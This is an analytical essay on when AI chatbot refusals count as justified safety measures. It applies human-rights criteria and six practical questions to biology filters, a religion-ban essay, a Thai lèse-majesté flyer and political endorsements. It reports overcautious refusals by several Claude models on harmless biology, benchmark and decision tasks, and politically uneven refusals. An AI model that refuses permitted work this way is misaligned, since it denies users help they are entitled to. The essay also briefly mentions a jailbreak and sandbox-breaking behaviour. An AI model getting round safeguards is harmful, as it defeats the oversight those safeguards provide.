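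Two of the three conditions are easy to apply to companies. A published usage policy takes the place of a clear law, and necessity means much the same as it does for governments. The third condition, a legitimate aim, is harder to apply because a company can reasonably restrict speech for reasons a government can't, such as staying on one subject or avoiding embarrassment. A bank's assistant that won't discuss abortion violates nobody's rights. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept strict controls for specialised chatbots but expect more of general-purpose ones, which people use to explore ideas. They also consider some safeguards necessary, and ask whether the restrictions are clearly defined and proportionate.

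A company that fails the human-rights test may therefore have made an ordinary business or editorial choice, but it shouldn't describe that choice as safety. The choice also becomes harder to defend as more people depend on the same few models.

### What the Oversight Board wants companies to disclose

The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish their responses to government requests that affect a model's output, at every stage from training to after release. They should also publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with human-rights law, and check whether their models have accidentally absorbed restrictive laws. Businesses that build on a model should get documentation of its safety restrictions.

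The Board also wants users to receive a specific notice when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced a refusal, and to be told which country's law was involved. Meta has done something similar on its social networks since 2024, telling users when it removes a post because of a government request.

Notices would be harder to provide for a chatbot. When a filter blocks something, the company can give an accurate reason because it knows which category of content the filter detected. But when a model has learned a refusal in training, the company may not know the cause, and the model's explanation is unreliable. An honest company would sometimes have to say in the notice that it doesn't know the reason, which would at least be better than citing a policy that doesn't exist.

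### Six questions an outsider can check

Outsiders rarely have the documents to apply the human-rights test in full. They can, however, ask six more practical questions:

1. **Does the company name a specific, serious harm?** It should be possible to say who would get hurt and how. "Sensitive" describes a topic, not an injury.
2. **Does the answer add an ability that the user lacks?** A researcher can compare it with what a search engine, a library or another chatbot provides.
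3. **Does the model treat opposing viewpoints alike?** Paired prompts can test this.
4. **Would a milder step do?** Options include a warning, a partial answer or access for vetted users. When Copilot would not summarise an article on the war in Gaza, El Touny suggested a disclaimer or an age check instead.
5. **Is the rule public, is the stated reason true, and can the user appeal?**
6. **Did a government ask for the restriction?**

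The third question does not exactly match any of the three conditions. It helps show whether a company's stated aim is its real one, since a rule against harm should apply regardless of which side the harm serves.

### Steps for making a pathogen more dangerous

If a user asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, the potential harm is specific and extremely serious, because an outbreak could kill people with no connection to the user. The request also takes no political side, so the question about viewpoints barely applies.

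Whether the answer adds an ability is harder to establish. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic's tests showed the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", including capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. If that is right, a refusal does keep those capabilities from such a person. But the evidence comes from the company that imposed the restriction, and publishing the details would create the danger the restriction is meant to prevent.

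Anthropic has tried several steps milder than a complete ban. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards let the company offer it to everyone. Organisations working on beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through two verification programs for Mythos, a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic also passed blocked biology requests to an older model.

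Fable's safeguards were less proportionate. At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, called the safeguards "overeager" and not especially precise. It also noted that Fable came with a 30-day data retention policy, which reduces users' privacy.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and cut the number of biology requests diverted to the older model by about 85%. It kept restrictions on work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic described its safeguards as strong as before.

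If these changes let almost nothing dangerous through, most of the original blocks protected nobody. Anthropic could still have been right to launch with a crude filter, because it may have had no better one ready and the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone. But a restriction that blocks so much harmless work is justified only while the company is trying to narrow it.

Vetted access is open to organisations, so students and independent researchers may have no way to get it. Anthropic also decides which uses count as beneficial. If it published how many applications it rejects and why, outsiders could check whether its decisions are based on risk rather than the applicant's politics.

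Government pressure contributed to one of Fable 5's safeguards. The US had imposed export controls in response to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on July 1, 2026, Fable 5 had a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks this jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". Such pressure deserves disclosure, but it is weak evidence of ideological gatekeeping, because the government was concerned about a jailbreak, not an opinion.

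### Filters that block harmless work

A filter's mistakes can show how closely it follows the harm it is supposed to prevent. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark, tested models on tasks ranging from answering a chat message to controlling a laboratory robot. In the single-exchange tests, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 episodes. Of these, 27 came from one task in which the plan would have mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas, a harm that an outsider can easily name.

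Even a well-targeted filter may not prevent every hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 still carried out the hazardous action in 11% to 31% of episodes on dangerous tasks, depending on the setting, compared with 0% to 9% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of these actions risked laboratory accidents, which a filter against deliberate misuse may not be designed to catch.

Other filters react to a subject that only sounds dangerous. *Non-Functional Requirements to Hyperparameter Translation for Quantum Software via LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could choose suitable settings for quantum-computing software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned no usable answer in 13 cases, all on themes such as volcanic aerosols or antiviral molecules. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each passed 12 of those 13. The researchers think refusals probably caused Claude's failures.

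The researchers selected these 13 cases because Claude had failed them, so its score of zero makes its performance look worse than it was. Claude avoided this kind of failure in the other 37 of the test's 50 cases, which covered the same themes. Still, these refusals would fail the first two questions, because choosing software settings doesn't give anyone a weapon.

The refusals of Claude Opus 5.5 are even harder to explain. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a certain reward and a gamble, such as a fixed number of tokens or a 50% chance of 20. They had to exclude Opus 5.5 because a safety filter refused so many of these harmless choices, without giving a reason. Changing the order of the two options moved the refusal rate between 89% and 1%. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, refused none.

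The refusals in Mikaelson and colleagues' study depended on which option came first. A cautious decision-maker has no reason to care about order, so a badly calibrated filter seems a better explanation than extreme risk aversion, the explanation given in the study's introduction. The order effect also makes ideology an implausible cause. But the refusals included no reason and no mention of a harm, so the researchers could neither correct the problem nor measure the model. A restriction can therefore be unjustified without favouring any side.

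### An essay for outlawing a religion

A user asks for an essay arguing that the government should outlaw a particular religion. The policy would violate freedom of religion, which the same treaty protects, and a persuasive essay might add to hostility toward believers. But no one can point to a specific injury that one essay addressed to lawmakers would cause. People also hold this position in real life, and students and journalists may need to understand it. Russia's Supreme Court, for instance, banned the Jehovah's Witnesses organisation in 2017.

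The answer changes if the user wants the essay to encourage attacks on worshippers. The treaty requires governments to prohibit religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, so a refusal would have a recognised legal basis. The discrimination part of that rule is hard to apply here, because outlawing a religion is itself discrimination. A reader could argue that the rule covers every essay calling for such a ban, but that reading would rule out arguing for many bad laws.

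A chatbot's help with the essay gives people little new ability, since they have written such things for centuries without it. Volume is the exception, because a campaign could use a chatbot to produce thousands of different letters that appear to come from ordinary citizens. A limit on bulk production would address that problem better than a ban on the argument.

A model that refuses this essay would almost certainly write one defending religious freedom, so the refusal would be viewpoint-based. The company could reply that it protects every religion equally, which a researcher could test by changing the name of the religion. That would be a real form of even-handedness, but between possible targets rather than between the two sides of the argument.

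The model could also take a milder step, such as writing the essay as one side of a debate or summarising the arguments that supporters make. Most models in Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' test already summarised supporters' arguments for contentious positions. The researchers also found that usage policies are vague and only weakly grounded in human rights, so a user may not be able to predict which version a company allows.

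On balance, safety is a poor reason for refusing to write an essay that argues for a change in the law. A company may still prefer not to produce such essays, but it should present that preference as editorial policy.

### A flyer mocking Thailand's king

Thailand punishes insults to the king with three to 15 years in prison. When the Oversight Board asked for five flyers against King Vajiralongkorn, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick refused all five, and Gemini 3 Pro refused four. All three wrote every flyer criticising King Charles III.

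The harm here is specific and serious, but it comes from the Thai government's response to the flyer. The risk also depends on where people use the flyer. The Board's requests came from Australia but mentioned a protest in Thailand, so a model could reasonably treat the flyer as one that someone would hand out there.

A warning about the law would address most of that risk. The user could then decide whether to take it, as protesters have long done. A refusal prevents little, because anyone can draw a rude flyer, and also affects people in Brisbane who face no comparable danger.

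Gemini's stated reason also fails the fifth question, because Thailand's lèse-majesté law does not apply to a user in Australia. Even though the law is public and its penalties are explicit, it still fails the human-rights test, because protecting a ruler from criticism is not a legitimate aim.

The company's position is more difficult inside Thailand, where its local staff could face arrest. Social media companies have sometimes responded to such laws by geo-blocking, which hides a post in one country but not elsewhere. The Board describes this as a less restrictive way to comply. A chatbot could likewise refuse the flyer only to users in Thailand and tell them that Thai law is the reason. This law-based refusal would still serve state censorship, but it would not extend the censorship abroad or present it as a safety measure.

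### Whether a rule deserves obedience

Gemini's reply assumed that a model should help uphold the lèse-majesté law. Pattison and two other philosophers tested this assumption on a much larger scale in *Blind Refusal*. They defined a blind refusal as a model's refusal to help break a rule without considering whether the rule is defensible.

They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate 1,290 requests from imaginary users who wanted to get round a rule. Each request belonged to one of five groups:

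- The rule is fair and properly applied. These cases served as the control group.
- The authority behind the rule is illegitimate, as when it has seized power.
- The content of the rule is unjust, arbitrary or obsolete.
- The rule is sound but somebody is applying it unfairly, for example retroactively.
- The rule is valid, but the user has a compelling reason to break it.

The authorities ranged from national governments to employers, landlords and clubs. AI reviewers removed cases that were implausible or whose injustice would not be immediately clear to a politically moderate observer. They also flagged cases where a useful answer would require dangerous knowledge. The researchers then sent the requests to 18 model configurations, and GPT-5.4 judged the responses without being told which model had produced them.

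| | Share of responses that helped |
|---|---|
| Fair rules (control group) | 4.2% |
| Rules that did not deserve obedience | 24.6% |
| Grok 4, fair rules | 33.5% |
| Grok 4, rules that did not deserve obedience | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 models, rules that did not deserve obedience | 7.7% to 10.8% |

The models declined to help in 14,650 (75.4%) of the 19,430 cases where the rule did not deserve to be followed. Danger explains only part of this, since they still declined in 59.6% of the cases not flagged for dangerous knowledge.

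Pattison describes Grok 4 as more permissive rather than more discerning, because it also helped with a third of the requests to break fair rules. That is mostly right, since Grok gives far more help with breaking fair rules than is typical. But it does distinguish between fair and unfair rules, and the gap between its rates of help for the two, 24.5 percentage points, is slightly larger than the average of about 20.

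The headline figure needs some caution. It counts deflections as refusals, so a model that sent a tenant to a lawyer instead of explaining how to evade the landlord's rule counted as unhelpful, even though a lawyer is sometimes the better suggestion. The prompts also give the model enough information to see that the rule is unfair, whereas a real user gives only one side of the story and may be lying. Because the researchers kept only obvious injustices, their results offer little evidence about rules on which reasonable people disagree.

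Two human reviewers agreed closely with the judge about whether a response had helped. They also found that the judge overcounted how often models engaged with the reason for doubting a rule, so the study's figure of 57.5% is probably too high.

The study also considers whether a rule is legitimate, which a harm test can miss. A model might reasonably treat lawbreaking as a sign of possible harm, but a law against criticising the king and a law against poisoning wells do not deserve the same deference. Checking the rule against human-rights standards gives a clear answer for the Thai flyer. A model has much less basis for putting its own judgment above the authority's on a disputed tax or a strict school dress code.

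### An endorsement of a political campaign

A user might ask a chatbot which candidate it endorses. An endorsement would not give the user any new ability, and refusing to give one would not prevent any specific injury. If preventing harm were the only good reason to refuse, the chatbot would have to answer.

A model can still reasonably decline to endorse a candidate, provided it declines for every candidate. The user doesn't get the model's opinion but can ask for facts, arguments or help writing their own endorsement. A model that helped one party's supporters write endorsements but refused to help the other's would be restricting a viewpoint, and its general reluctance to give opinions would not justify the difference.

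The Oversight Board's results show why a company might prefer that its chatbot give no opinion on governments. All 60 opinions DeepSeek-V3 gave about China's authorities were favourable, while none of the 60 Grok 4 Fast gave about Turkey's were. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could spread such leanings widely, whether or not its developer intended them. The Board says a company with clear preferences for or against governments should make them public.

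Refusals also need checking for uneven treatment. On average across models, refusal rates were equal for opinions about restrictive and permissive governments, but some individual models treated the two differently. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often when asked about permissive governments, and Gemini 3 Pro less often. The Board notes that Anthropic has published its aim of political even-handedness, while Google has announced nothing comparable for Gemini. This makes it easier for users to hold Anthropic to its stated aim.

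### Where the answers conflict

| Question | More dangerous pathogen | Essay for outlawing a religion | Flyer mocking Thailand's king | Model's own endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, serious harm? | Yes | Only with incitement | Yes, in Thailand, from the state | No |
| Added ability? | Yes, by Anthropic's tests | Little, except in bulk | Little | No |
| Does refusing treat opposing views alike? | No political sides | No | Praise untested, but other leaders treated differently | Yes, if it covers every candidate |
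| Would a milder step do? | Partly, through vetted access | Yes, a debate format | Yes, a warning or a local block | Yes, balanced information |
| Public rule, true reason, appeal? | Rule public in outline, exact triggers secret | Rule often vague | Stated reason wrong for users abroad | Varies by company |
| Government involvement? | Pressure over a related safeguard | Depends on local hate-speech law | A law, but no known request | US purchasing rules favour neutrality |
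| Is refusal justified? | Yes | Usually not as safety | Not outside Thailand | Yes, as a product choice |

The six questions can't work as a points system. The refusal to endorse a candidate is reasonable even though it fails the first two. The refusal to mock the king is wrong for most users, although the danger involved is real. Secrecy counts against a speech rule but may help make a biology filter effective.

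It makes sense to ask first whether an answer could cause harm and whether it would add to what the user can already do. If a company can show both, it has a good reason to restrict the answer, and the remaining question is whether the restriction is narrow enough. If it can't show both, the refusal is a product choice or a response to a law, and equal treatment and honesty about the reason matter most. Government involvement is a reason to examine the other criteria more closely, since officials can ask for good restrictions as well as bad ones.

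This order still leaves hard cases in the middle. The essay on religion could contribute to serious harm without making anyone much more able to cause it, and people will disagree about whether a small contribution justifies a restriction.

### Objections to the criteria

Critics can reasonably say that deciding what counts as harm is political. Whether a company refuses to write the essay on religion depends on whether it regards humiliation as a serious injury or counts only physical injury. Even the pathogen case requires a value judgment about how much medical research to give up for a small reduction in the risk of an outbreak.

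Some judgments about harm are much less partisan than others. Few people of any political persuasion want an epidemic, which would kill supporters of every party. A company could ask reviewers with opposing politics to assess a sample of refused requests, and classify a harm as contested if only one side recognises it. This would expose a partisan definition of harm but would not resolve the underlying dispute. Reviewers would probably split over medical advice for transgender teenagers, for example, and the company would still have to choose a policy. At most, it could acknowledge to the side that disagreed that it had made a choice.

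Treating two positions equally can mislead users, because the evidence for them is often unequal. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, so a chatbot shouldn't give equal space to the claim that there is one. It should instead hold claims from both sides to the same standard of evidence. A researcher could test this by choosing two equally weak claims, one popular on the left and one on the right, and checking whether the chatbot corrects them equally firmly. The chatbot could also help a user write a one-sided essay without endorsing it.

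But somebody has to decide which claims are equally weak, and that judgment can change. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as investigations into the virus's origin continued. A chatbot company enforcing the same judgment would have refused to discuss a claim that many serious people soon wanted to examine. Uncertainty is a good reason to answer with caveats rather than refuse, but the company still has to decide how strong the caveats should be.

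Publishing the rules can also help the people they are meant to stop. According to Constantin, Anthropic says bad actors disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research. A detailed description of the company's biology filter would show them which disguises work. The company can reduce this risk by publishing the forbidden categories, the reasons for them and the filter's error rates, while showing the exact triggers only to independent evaluators.

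Rules about political speech rarely need to be secret, because someone who learns that a chatbot won't mock kings gains no dangerous knowledge. In biology and cybersecurity, secrecy and accountability will still conflict to some extent. A scientist wrongly blocked by a filter may never learn which word triggered it, and fully explaining the decision on appeal would also help an attacker.
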